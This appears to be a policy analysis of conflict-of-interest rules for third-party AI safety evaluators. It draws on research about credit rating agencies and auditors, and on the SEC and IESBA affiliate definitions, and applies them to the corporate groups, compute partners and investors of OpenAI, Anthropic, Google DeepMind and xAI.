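Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, usually for a fee from the borrower. The agency's owners may also hold shares in the borrower, a less direct tie. Ownership concerned regulators in 1984, when Security Pacific Bank proposed to buy Duff and Phelps, then the fourth-largest agency. The Federal Reserve Board ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings if the purchase went ahead, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

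Moody's became a listed company in 2000, with two large and stable shareholders. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway owned 16.4% on average over the following decade, and the asset manager Davis Selected Advisors owned 6.9%. Both held shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's rated the bonds of the two shareholders' important holdings more favourably than its competitors S&P and Fitch did.

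A working version of the study, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015), covers 9,550 bonds issued between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 927 came from companies that made up at least 0.25% of the portfolio of one of the two shareholders. The study used the difference between the Moody's and S&P ratings of each bond, to cancel out anything both agencies had treated the same way. Moody's rated the linked bonds 0.467 notches higher relative to S&P, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A+ to AA-. This lowered the interest on an average bond by roughly $400,000 a year. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's was also 71 days slower for linked companies.

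Shared skill at recognising sound companies doesn't seem to explain why Moody's favoured companies that Berkshire and Davis held. The study looked at companies that the two shareholders had held both before and after Moody's was listed, and found that Moody's didn't favour them before 2000 but did later. It also found no sign that Moody's knew more about the linked companies. Moody's higher ratings didn't go with a lower estimated risk of default, and its downgrades of these companies moved the market in credit insurance no more than its other downgrades did.

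This evidence is good but not experimental. The 927 bonds came from far fewer companies, so a few frequent borrowers could heavily affect the result, although the authors adjusted their margins of error for repeated issues by the same company. None of the newly issued linked bonds defaulted within two years, which ruled out the most direct test of whether the ratings were too high. Moody's told the Financial Times that ownership of its shares "has absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions".

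Other researchers have found similar results using different methods. Yixiao Jiang, in *Semiparametric Estimation of a Credit Rating Model*, found that the bias in Moody's ratings varied with how much Moody's and the borrower overlapped in their institutional owners. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a preprint, compares the ratings of companies linked to Berkshire with an estimate of what those ratings would have been without the link, and reports significant and persistent inflation. These studies make a statistical accident less likely, but all of them concern Moody's, and another evaluator might be less influenced by its owners.

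There is less evidence about the shareholders of an evaluator's parent company. S&P was a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill, and only one investor, Goldman Sachs, met the study's test for a large and stable McGraw-Hill shareholder, and then for only three quarters. The working version reported a significant bias towards Goldman's holdings, but the published abstract describes this as "some weak evidence". It would be unwise to rely on this result when deciding whether independence rules should cover a parent company's shareholders.

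The evidence supports a test based on the size and duration of a holding. Davis's stake never reached the 20% at which accountants often presume significant influence, and Berkshire's average stake was also below it, so a rule that counted an evaluator's owners only from 20% would have missed most of the ties in the study. According to Jiang, companies in which Moody's shareholders had invested issued 90% of the bonds that Moody's rated between 2001 and 2016, so a rule that counted every shareholder would have disqualified Moody's from most of its work. Kedia and colleagues found no significant favouritism towards the holdings of shareholders who had not kept at least 5% of Moody's for three years. Among the linked companies, the bias grew with the size of the shareholders' stake and with how long they had held it.

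The nearest equivalent in AI would be an investor with large, lasting stakes in both an evaluator and the developer it evaluates. The study doesn't test the reverse case, in which the evaluator owns shares in the developer's parent or investors.

### When the evaluator sells other services

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie say Andersen failed to act on signs of fraud because it feared upsetting a valuable client. They may well be right, but a single case can't show how much the consulting fees mattered, because losing Enron as a client would have ended Andersen's audit fees too.

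Accounting researchers have tested this question on larger samples, with conflicting results. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors. A year later Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew showed that this result depended on how researchers measured fees and earnings. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied whether auditors warned that a struggling company might fail, and found no significant link with non-audit fees.

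The null results don't prove that selling other services to audit clients is harmless. A company that buys a lot of advice may differ from other companies in ways that also affect its accounts, and an auditor may learn things as an adviser that improve its audit. Either could hide a real loss of independence. But the conflicting results make it hard to defend Koivula and Tlaie's statement that empirical work on financial auditing shows a systematic bias towards management, at least for sales of other services.

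Research on ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, gives a clearer result and is more relevant to corporate groups. A study summarised by Mirova, an asset manager, found that after credit rating agencies acquired ESG raters, companies that already had a relationship with the credit rating business received higher ESG ratings. Before the acquisitions, their ratings had not diverged from those of comparable companies. The increase was 0.214 for the third of companies with the most intensive relationships and 0.108 for the third with the least intensive. It was smaller for companies that disclosed more about their ESG performance, perhaps because outsiders could more easily notice an inflated rating.

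In that case the evaluator's own group had the commercial tie. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if its parent sold cloud software to the developer. Neither that study nor the three accounting studies examined evaluators that sell services to a client's affiliates. The accounting studies don't separate out the income an auditor earns from a client's parent or sister companies. This research therefore includes no close match for the €600,000 contract with the Irish subsidiary.

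### How a role affects private judgement

Independence rules mostly assume that a biased evaluator knows the truth but has a reason not to report it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether a role can also change what someone privately believes.

In one experiment, 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms each read five difficult accounting cases, though nine later withdrew their answers. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, and the cases were hypothetical. The result may also understate the bias, because the participants had good reasons to be careful: the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and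 they had recently left Arthur Andersen.

The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side. They then gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the value chosen by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel chose $14 million, while sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents' private valuations favored the side they had advised, even though the bonus rewarded accuracy.

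This private bias did not differ significantly between agents who received a fixed fee, those who shared in their client's gains, and those who hoped for future business from the client. The authors concluded that working for a partisan mattered more than the financial reward.

This experiment isn't enough for drafters to conclude that money is harmless. It had only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, and only a few dollars were at stake. It is weak evidence of how a lead auditor would behave if their shares in a developer were worth millions.

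A third experiment, with another 112 people, varied how well agents knew their clients. The agents' role again biased their private valuations, and a few minutes of friendly conversation made no significant difference. The agents were also overconfident. Although 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, only 25% were right.

An evaluator's sincere belief that it is objective is therefore weak evidence of independence. The experiments also give some support to rules against self-review, such as the one in California's AB 1405, because a firm that has helped a developer argue that its model is safe may later believe the argument because it helped make it. The parallel is imperfect because the agents had to take a side minutes before they gave a private opinion, whereas an evaluator's earlier work for a developer may be technical and years old.

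### The argument over licensed verifiers

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl uses credit ratings to argue against a popular proposal under which the government would set outcome-based safety standards for AI and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would receive some protection from liability. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom supports a version of this plan, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar one.

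Scholl objects that developers would choose their own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Strict agencies lost business at once, while lenient ones faced penalties only years later, and these were never large enough to threaten their survival. Scholl expects licensed AI verifiers to respond to the same incentives by doing the minimum that the government requires, quickly and cheaply.

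In Scholl's account, supporters of licensing reply that a verifier couldn't attract clients by lowering the standard, because the government would set it, and that a verifier that failed to uphold it could lose its licence and its whole business. They add that competition would give verifiers a reason to improve the science of measuring AI safety. Hadfield and Clark's proposal would let a verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer and still keep it as a client, which would make it easier to be strict.

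The threat of losing its licence disciplines a verifier only if the government discovers the failure in time and is willing to act. Scholl points out that rating agencies had government approval too, and that governments have been reluctant to let large accounting firms collapse because so few would be left. Research on bond ratings also supports his account of the incentives. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) found that Moody's ratings became more favourable relative to S&P's after Moody's was listed, especially for clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, whose work Kedia and colleagues cite, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse as competition from Fitch increased. Their finding gives reason to doubt that competition among verifiers would improve their work when clients choose them.

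Scholl exaggerates, however, when he says that assigning verifiers at random would destroy the incentive to innovate. The auditors in Gujarat couldn't compete for the plants in the reformed group, but they could earn more by being accurate. A similar bonus for AI verifiers would require someone to establish the right answer, which is much harder for the risk of a cyberattack than for the amount of dust in a chimney.

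### How far the findings apply to AI evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie argue that AI evaluators' financial dependence on developers puts the credibility of their assessments at risk, and they propose paying assessors from a pooled fund instead. They rely on Enron and financial auditing, and offer no measurements of AI evaluators. A direct test would compare what evaluators with different funding concluded about the same model. This would be difficult because contract terms are often secret and evaluators seldom apply the same tests.

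The table lists the ties that a rule might cover and the closest evidence for each.

| Tie | Closest evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays the evaluator | Large effect in the Gujarat experiment | The reform changed several things at once |
| A large, long-term owner of the evaluator also owns part of the developer | Moderate effect on Moody's ratings | One agency; not an experiment |
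| The evaluator has worked on the developer's behalf | Effect on private judgement in three experiments | Small samples and artificial tasks |
| The evaluator sells the developer other services | Conflicting results in accounting | Companies that buy more services may differ in other ways |
| A company in the evaluator's group sells services to the developer | Higher ESG ratings after acquisitions | One study, in a different field |
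| The evaluator owns shares in the developer | Inference from the obvious incentive | None of these studies tests it directly |
| The evaluator earns income from the developer's affiliates | Inference from the parent's control | None of these studies tests it directly |
| The evaluator depends on the developer's compute supplier | Inference from the supplier's interests | None of these studies tests it directly |

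The ties that none of these studies tests include shareholdings in the developer, which Illinois prohibits most clearly. That is no reason to permit them, because the conflict of interest is so plain that few people would ask for an experiment. The conflict is less certain for more distant ties.

The size of an effect in one field is a poor guide to its size in another. Gujarat's auditors were commercial firms in a market where the usual price didn't cover the work, and many seem to have invented their readings. An AI evaluator that publishes its methods would take a greater risk by inventing a result, because others could repeat some of its tests once the model was public. But AI evaluation leaves more to judgement, such as which of GPT-5.4's successes METR should exclude, and a biased reviewer could affect such a decision without fabricating anything. Kedia and colleagues suspected for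 a similar reason that bias would be greater for complicated financial products than for ordinary bonds, although they lacked the data to test this fully.

Motives also differ, since METR had no fee to protect at OpenAI. But its concern about future invitations is much like an auditor's worry about being hired again, and there are far fewer frontier developers to evaluate than there were plants to audit in Gujarat. Some evaluators may instead be biased against a developer and look for reasons to criticise it, but none of these studies measured that bias.

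Whether this evidence applies to companies around the developer depends on who can punish the evaluator for an unfavourable report. The Irish subsidiary could cancel its software contract, and its parent could tell it to, so the pressure would work much as it did in Gujarat. The cloud company is a harder case because it owns 25% of the developer and so has a reason to want good news, but its free computing would affect the evaluator's judgement only if the evaluator thought the company might withdraw it after an unfavourable report.

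## Deciding which companies in the group the rule covers

An independence rule can cover only the company that signs the evaluator's contract, or it can also cover that company's subsidiaries, every company under common control with it, or companies linked to it by significant influence. Each extension covers more companies that could reward or punish an evaluator, but makes it harder to find an evaluator with no ties to any covered company.

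The signatory is the easiest company to identify, but the developer chooses which company signs. A group could sign through a subsidiary with a few employees and no suppliers, and almost any evaluator would be independent of that subsidiary. Adding the signatory's subsidiaries would cover the €600,000 software contract in Ireland if the US developer signs and owns the Irish company, but it would still leave out the parent, as the EU Code of Practice does. A common-control boundary includes the parent and everything it controls, which is how Illinois defines "affiliate" when it counts a developer's revenue. The widest boundary also includes companies in which the developer holds a large minority stake and companies that hold such a stake in the developer, although including outside investors creates other problems.

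Financial auditors already work with rules that reach this far, and those rules attach conditions about size to the more distant companies.

### The SEC and IESBA definitions

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its Rule 2-01, an auditor must be independent of the "audit client", meaning the company it audits and that company's affiliates. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) gave the list of affiliates in paragraph (f)(4) its current form. The IESBA (2025) ethics code has a similar list of "related entities". In the table, "client" means only the company under audit.

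| Company's link to the client | When the SEC counts it | When IESBA counts it as a related entity |
|---|---|---|
| It controls the client | Always | If the client is material to it |
| The client controls it | Always | Always |
| It is a sister company, under common control with the client | If it and the client are each material to the company that controls both | The same |
| The client has significant influence over it | Unless it is not material to the client | If the client's direct financial interest in it is material to the client |
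| It has significant influence over the client | Unless the client is not material to it | If its direct financial interest in the client is material to it |

The SEC has a separate and longer definition for investment funds and the firms that manage or sponsor them.

The SEC (2001) defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting shares, by contract, or otherwise". This wording matters because several AI developers choose their directors in unusual ways.

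The size conditions exclude companies with little reason to care about the audit. A shareholder with 25% of the client may badly want a favourable report if the stake is a large part of its wealth, but may hardly notice the report if the stake is a tiny part of it. Similarly, a client is unlikely to pressure its auditor over an investment that barely affects its accounts. Neither list sets a size condition for subsidiaries, because the client can give their managers orders and their results feed into the client's accounts.

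Until 2020 the SEC's independence rule covered every sister company of an audit client. In December 2019 the SEC proposed to exclude sisters that were not material to the parent. Most accounting firms that commented wanted it to also exclude all sisters when the client was not material to the parent, and the SEC agreed. It reasoned that sister companies usually can't make decisions for one another, and that an auditor and client are less likely to develop a shared interest through a sister when the client isn't material to the parent. It also wanted to reduce the work of tracking affiliates, especially in private equity groups that often buy and sell companies.

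The Consumer Federation of America and the Council of Institutional Investors opposed any size condition for sister companies. They cited research showing that auditors' judgements of materiality vary widely, so two honest firms could disagree about whether the rule covers the same sister company. The SEC didn't dispute the research but still considered materiality the right principle.

The SEC refused to add a size condition for parents, even though IESBA has one. A parent can usually influence the client's decisions even when the client is a small part of the group. Commenters also hadn't shown that parents were hard to identify, since parents change less often than sister companies. Both reasons apply to a laboratory inside a large technology company, so the SEC's rule is the better model on this point.

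Under the general standard in Rule 2-01(b), an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt its objectivity. The auditor must apply this standard even to ties with sister companies excluded from the SEC's list, if it knows about those ties or should know about them because of their size or importance. If the auditor can't get the information it needs to decide whether a sister is material, the SEC tells it to treat the sister as an affiliate. A legislature that copied the size conditions into a law like the Illinois Act, which has no equivalent general standard, would adopt the exemption without the protection that the SEC relied on to justify it.

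A circular definition can also leave the size conditions for sister companies with no effect. If "audit client" includes affiliates, and "affiliate" includes any company that the audit client controls, then the parent becomes part of the audit client and every company the parent controls becomes an affiliate, whatever its size. The SEC avoided this by using "entity under audit" in the parts of the definition that deal with control. An AI rule should likewise measure every relationship from one named developer, not from a term that already includes the group.

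IESBA's rule depends on whether the audit client is publicly traded, a distinction the SEC doesn't need. For a publicly traded client, the rule covers all related entities. For any other client, it automatically covers only the companies the client controls, but the audit team must include another related entity if the team knows, or has reason to believe, that a relationship involving that entity is relevant to the firm's independence.

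An audit of a developer's safety practices would ordinarily come under the IESBA code's separate part on other assurance work, where no related entity is covered automatically, not even a subsidiary. The audit team has to include a related entity only when it knows or has reason to believe that the entity is relevant to independence. A law that told AI auditors to follow the code would therefore adopt the narrowest version of the rule, and a drafter who wanted to cover the full list of related entities would need to say so in the law.

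The SEC's version may also change. At a webinar held by the CAQ, a US body for the audit profession, SEC chief accountant Kurt Hohl said the agency might revisit provisions that no longer suit modern business but would not propose anything before 2027 (summarized in *Conversation with SEC Leaders*, 2026). An AI law that refers to Rule 2-01 should specify whether it means the current text or any later version.

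### A numerical example

A hypothetical group shows how far the results can differ. Each company's figure is its total assets in billions of dollars, including those of its subsidiaries.

The parent has assets of 400. It owns 80% of a developer with assets of 120, and all of a sister company with assets of 2. The developer owns a European sales subsidiary with assets of 1 and holds 25% of the votes in a start-up, a stake worth 9. Neither the SEC nor IESBA sets a percentage for materiality, so in this example a company or stake is material to another company if it equals at least 5% of that company's assets.

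The developer is material to the parent because it makes up 30% of the parent's assets. The sister company makes up 0.5% of those assets, so it is not material to the parent. The stake in the start-up is material to the developer, at 7.5% of the developer's assets.

| Company | Common control | SEC | IESBA, publicly traded developer | IESBA, other developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if known to be relevant |
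| Sister | Yes | No | No | No |
| European sales subsidiary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up | No | Yes | Yes | Only if known to be relevant |

The two IESBA columns assume an audit of the developer's financial statements. Both exclude the sister because it doesn't meet the definition of a related entity, so even the provision for companies known to be relevant doesn't cover it. For the sister, an auditor would have to rely on the code's general duty to identify threats to the auditor's independence. The European subsidiary is half the sister's size, but every test includes it because the developer controls it.

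Suppose the parent instead has assets of 4,000. The developer is then 3% of the parent's size and no longer material to it. The SEC would still count the parent, but IESBA would not, even if the developer's shares were publicly traded. Both would also exclude every sister company, including one with assets of 1,000, because a sister counts only if the developer is also material to the parent. An evaluator therefore has fewer companies to consider when the parent is much larger than the developer.

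Intermediate holding companies can also change which sisters the rule covers. In one of the SEC's examples, five companies control the client through a chain, and the client is material to only two of them. All five count as parents. The auditor then looks for sisters beneath those two and checks whether each sister is material to the company that controls it. If the parent with assets of 4,000 placed its developer and a sister with assets of 10 under a holding company with assets of 150, both would be material to the holding company and the sister would count. Removing the holding company would exclude the sister, even with no change to the business.

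### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation held about 26% of the shares at the time, though later share sales may have reduced its stake. A rule that defined control as owning more than half of a company would treat the Foundation as a minority investor. Under the SEC's definition, the Foundation is a parent because of its power over the board, so an evaluator that depended on a Foundation grant would have a tie to an affiliate.

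The size conditions work badly for companies under the same parent. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in 2025. If the Foundation set up a second company outside OpenAI Group, that company would need assets of around $6.5 billion to reach 5% of the Foundation's wealth. A new safety institute or data-centre venture with $1 billion in assets would not count as a sister company, even if the same people appointed its board and OpenAI Group's.

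Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect a majority of the company's directors, but the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The SEC's test would depend only on whether the Trust has control. IESBA's would also depend on whether Anthropic is material to the Trust, and there is no obvious accounting method for measuring how much a company matters to a body that doesn't own it for profit.

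At Google, which companies the rule covers depends on which one is the developer being evaluated. Google DeepMind is the name of Google's AI laboratory, which has staff in several countries, and Google is owned by Alphabet. If Google is the developer, the rule automatically covers the British company that employs many of DeepMind's researchers, because it is a subsidiary. If the contract names the British company as the developer, Google and Alphabet are its parents. The SEC would count both parents, while IESBA would count each parent only if the British company were material to it, which is far from certain for a company as large as Alphabet.

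Alphabet's other businesses include Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs. An evaluator that earned most of its income from Isomorphic Labs would have an obvious reason not to annoy Alphabet. But under either accounting test, Isomorphic Labs would count as a sister of the developer only if it were material to Alphabet, and a young drug-discovery company probably isn't.

SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. As long as xAI remains a separate company, the SEC's approach would cover SpaceX as its parent. If SpaceX absorbed xAI, SpaceX would itself be the developer, and the other companies it controls would change from sisters, which are covered only under certain conditions, to subsidiaries, which are always covered. A drafter can avoid this change in coverage by treating sisters and subsidiaries alike.

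Elon Musk also runs Tesla. If he has the power to direct the policies of both Tesla and SpaceX, they are under common control in the ordinary sense, but the SEC's condition depends on whether each sister company is material to "the controlling entity". It isn't clear what it would mean for a company to be material to a person, or whether an accountant should compare it with his net worth. A rule for AI developers should state whether an individual can be the common controller, because many founders in this industry have great voting power.

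Some of these answers would change if the developer listed its shares. Under IESBA's test, an unlisted developer's parent and investors count only when the audit team knows they are relevant, but after a listing all related entities count. The SEC advises companies planning to go public to tell their auditors early, so that the auditors can check their own independence in time. Listed companies must also publish information about their ownership and main subsidiaries, which would help an evaluator. But US rules let them leave out subsidiaries that would be financially insignificant even when added together, so a small company with an important part in AI safety might not appear.

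### Whether financial size is the right measure

Suppose the sister company with assets of 2 stores the developer's model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, and runs the servers that customers use. If an evaluator designed the sister's access controls last year and is now auditing the developer's claim that its weights are hard to steal, the evaluator is reviewing its own work. Yet the SEC's and IESBA's lists both omit the sister, while including a sales office that has never handled a model.

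Accountants would answer that materiality isn't only arithmetic, and the SEC requires them to consider qualitative as well as quantitative factors. An older definition of "affiliate" from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, mentions both kinds of materiality, as does the *Glossary of Terms* (2025) from IAASA, the Irish accounting supervisor. A parent could lose its AI business if someone stole the weights, so the sister may be material to the parent. But a rule that depends on this argument leaves each evaluator to judge whether the most important companies are covered, and investor groups told the SEC that such judgements vary even on financial questions.

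Assets are a particularly poor measure of an AI company's size. US accounting rules require companies to record most research spending as an expense in the year they incur it, so a model that took billions of dollars to develop may add little to its owner's recorded assets. A laboratory that rents its computing power could look small beside a sister company that owns warehouses. Revenue would be a better measure for a mature developer, but not for one that has yet to release a product.

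A more basic problem is that these tests compare a company with its parent, but the pressure on an evaluator depends on how much the tie matters to the evaluator. The €600,000 contract would matter just as much to the evaluator if it were with the small sister company instead of the Irish subsidiary. The SEC considers how important a service is to the auditor under its general standard, but not in its definition of affiliates.

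### A test by function

A test by function would count a company based on what it does with the developer's models. The SEC's audit rules for investment funds offer a partial precedent. They count a sister company, regardless of its size, if its business is providing administrative, custodial, underwriting or transfer-agent services to the fund or its adviser. These companies hold the fund's assets, keep its records or sell its shares, so a tie to even a tiny one can compromise the audit.

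The IESBA code uses a related idea when several parties are responsible for the subject of an assurance engagement. A firm may decide not to apply all the independence provisions to a party if any threat to independence from that party would be trivial. One factor is how material the party's share of the subject matter is to the whole engagement. In an audit of model security, the company that guards the weights would have a large share, even if it were financially small.

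Another precedent is IRBA's *Revisions to the Definitions of Listed Entity and Public Interest Entity* (2023), part of the South African version of the code. For audits of group accounts, it includes any component at which audit work is performed, whether that component is a company, a business unit or an activity. A similar rule for AI would require an evaluator to be independent of each group company whose systems it inspects.

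IESBA has also found that ownership can be the wrong basis for deciding which companies to cover. IESBA (2025), a consultation paper on investment schemes and pension funds, reported that the definitions of "audit client" and "related entity" would not necessarily cover outside parties closely involved in running a scheme or preparing its accounts. An investment scheme can be little more than a legal shell that other companies operate. A group could organise its developer in a similar way, with one company owning the model and another employing the engineers.

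For an AI rule, a drafter could count any company in the group, whatever its size, that does at least one of the following:

- trains a frontier model or makes substantial changes to one
- stores the model's weights or controls access to them
- operates the systems through which staff or customers use the model
- designs, tests or runs safeguards that the evaluator will examine
- can approve, delay or stop the model's training or release

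The rule wouldn't cover a company merely for using the model. An advertising company that sends questions to a sister company's chatbot has no control over the chatbot's weights or safeguards. The drug-discovery company in Alphabet's group would be covered if it trained a frontier model or held the weights of one, but not because its scientists used Google's software.

Such a test can be hard for an evaluator to apply. Public records often show who owns a company, but usually only the developer knows which company stores the weights, and publishing that information might help someone steal them. The developer could instead give candidates for the audit a confidential list, and the rule could adopt the SEC's approach of treating as covered any company about which the evaluator can't get enough information. The developer would then have a reason to cooperate, since withholding the list would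 make more evaluators ineligible.

Functions can also move between companies faster than ownership changes. Engineers can copy weights to another company's servers in an afternoon, while a merger takes months. A list of covered companies that was accurate when the audit began might be wrong by the end, so the developer would have to report changes during the work. The SEC expects something similar when acquisitions or other transactions change which companies are material, and it makes both clients and auditors responsible.

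The items on the list will cause disputes too. A company that employs the data centre's security guards arguably helps to control access to the weights, and one that tests a chatbot's tone of voice may claim that it doesn't test a safeguard. A closed list with examples would reduce these disputes but not end them. They seem no worse than disputes about whether a sister company is material, and they at least concern the subject of the audit.

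The main objection to a rule based only on function is that it can miss financial dependence, which the accounting tests were designed to catch. If the Irish subsidiary performs none of the listed functions, the rule would ignore its contract with the evaluator. A function test might still catch self-review more reliably than the accounting tests, so it can supplement a boundary based on control but shouldn't replace one.

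How much the function test adds depends on which companies the rule already covers. If the rule covers every company under common control, whatever its size, the test brings in no other company from inside the group. It would still help decide how strictly to treat a tie. For example, the rule could disqualify an evaluator that designed access controls for the sister company that stores the weights, but require only disclosure from one that sold office software to the advertising company. If the drafter keeps the accountants' size conditions, the function test becomes essential, because no other part of the rule is sure to cover a small company that holds the weights.

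Covering the whole group without a size condition is simpler, and the SEC's reasons for abandoning that approach are weaker for AI evaluators. The SEC was regulating accounting firms with thousands of clients. It estimated that the four largest firms audit 49.2% of all companies registered with it and more than 80% of registered investment companies. These firms also sell advice throughout the economy. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* reports that the chairman and an audit committee member of one company told a meeting attended by Hohl that they had no choice of auditor. A specialist evaluator with €4 million in revenue can check its few customers against a list of group companies in a day. Most frontier developers also don't belong to private equity groups whose membership changes every month.

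A large accounting firm that wanted to audit Google would have to give up more business, since it may sell services to dozens of Alphabet's companies. A blanket ban on such ties could leave only small evaluators eligible, some of them without the staff for the job. But with exemptions, a rule can cover even a small sister company without disqualifying everyone who has ever bought something from the group. The SEC's rule on business relationships exempts an auditor that is merely "a consumer in the ordinary course of business". Under a similar exemption, an evaluator could pay for a SpaceX satellite connection and still audit xAI.

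## Deciding whether compute suppliers and investors are covered

A rule that covers every company in the developer's group still leaves out the cloud company in the hypothetical case, which owns 25% of the developer and gives the evaluator free compute. The SEC's and IESBA's lists can include such an investor, but neither includes a supplier that owns no shares in the developer, however much it sells.

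The omission does little harm at most companies, because the result of one customer's audit matters little to an office landlord or an electricity supplier. In frontier AI, a few suppliers expect much of their growth to come from a few developers, and several of these suppliers also own stakes in those developers.

### How a compute partner gains from a favourable evaluation

Owning shares in a developer gives a compute partner the most direct interest in an evaluation's result. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from a revaluation after a funding round. An evaluation that led Anthropic to hold back a model could reverse some of those gains.

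A compute supplier's interest in the outcome of an evaluation depends on its contract. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts even if it uses less capacity than it expected. A bad evaluation wouldn't reduce those minimums, but the suppliers still need Anthropic to be able to pay, and any orders above the minimum depend on its growth. SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models, is more exposed. It has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of capacity, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

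Some suppliers also sell the developer's models. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, sales through the three companies' clouds produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The companies keep a fee on each sale. Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue.

Suppliers also hope for future orders, and some build for them in advance. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes Rainier, an Amazon data-centre campus dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. Amazon could presumably find other tenants for it, but perhaps not quickly or at the same price.

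A partner may also have a reason to want an unfavourable evaluation. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer their own AI models, and Anthropic warns investors that these companies could favour those models over Claude. An evaluator that depended on Google might feel pressure to be lenient towards Anthropic because Google owns part of the company, or harsh because Google competes with it. Either would compromise the evaluation, so applying the rule doesn't require predicting which.

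### The relationships in late 2026

Anthropic's relationships are the better documented because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports the Amazon and Google stakes from an amended filing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum cloud spending. In late 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft first promised to invest in Anthropic, in a joint announcement that invest24 reproduced. According to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, both then joined a $26 billion private share sale alongside the public offering, with Nvidia buying $10 billion of the shares.

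For OpenAI, the firmest figures come from Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the investments by Amazon and Nvidia, though The Information reported that Amazon would initially pay only $15 billion of its $50 billion, with the rest subject to conditions. CentrumXP reports OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Oracle contract is less certain because its $300 billion value appears in a short market summary, *Microsoft Secures $250B Azure Commitments While Oracle Lands $300B AI Cloud Deal*, not in a filing by either company.

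| Partner and developer | Partner's equity | Votes and board rights | Purchase commitment | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 25% | Cannot appoint directors | $250 billion of Azure services | Agreement of October 2025; stake at June 2026 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion promised: about 6%, or 2% on the first payment | Cannot appoint directors | $38 billion, later expanded by $100 billion | November 2025; February 2026 |
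| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30 billion: about 3.5% | Cannot appoint directors | Computing for running models; value not stated | February 2026 |
| Oracle and OpenAI | None known | None known | About $300 billion | Reported in September 2025 |
| AMD and OpenAI | None known; OpenAI has warrants for AMD shares | None known | Chips drawing 6 gigawatts | October 2025 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7%, or 23.8% if all its notes became shares | No votes, board seat or observer | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
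| Google and Anthropic | 13.7% | No votes | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion promised in 2025, plus shares bought in 2026; below 5% | Probably no votes | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $10 billion promised in 2025; $10 billion of shares bought in 2026; below 5% | Probably no votes | Systems drawing up to 1 gigawatt at first | November 2025; November 2026 |

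The percentages for Amazon and Nvidia in OpenAI are estimates, calculated by dividing each investment by $852 billion, OpenAI's value including the new money. They don't account for any later share sales. It is unclear whether Nvidia's $10 billion purchase of Anthropic shares fulfilled its earlier promise or was in addition to it.

Large investors have few votes at OpenAI or Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes non-voting Class N shares, held by "primarily strategic business partners". A company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Amazon and Google had no ordinary votes, although their shares were together worth more than $300 billion at the offering price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30%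 of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

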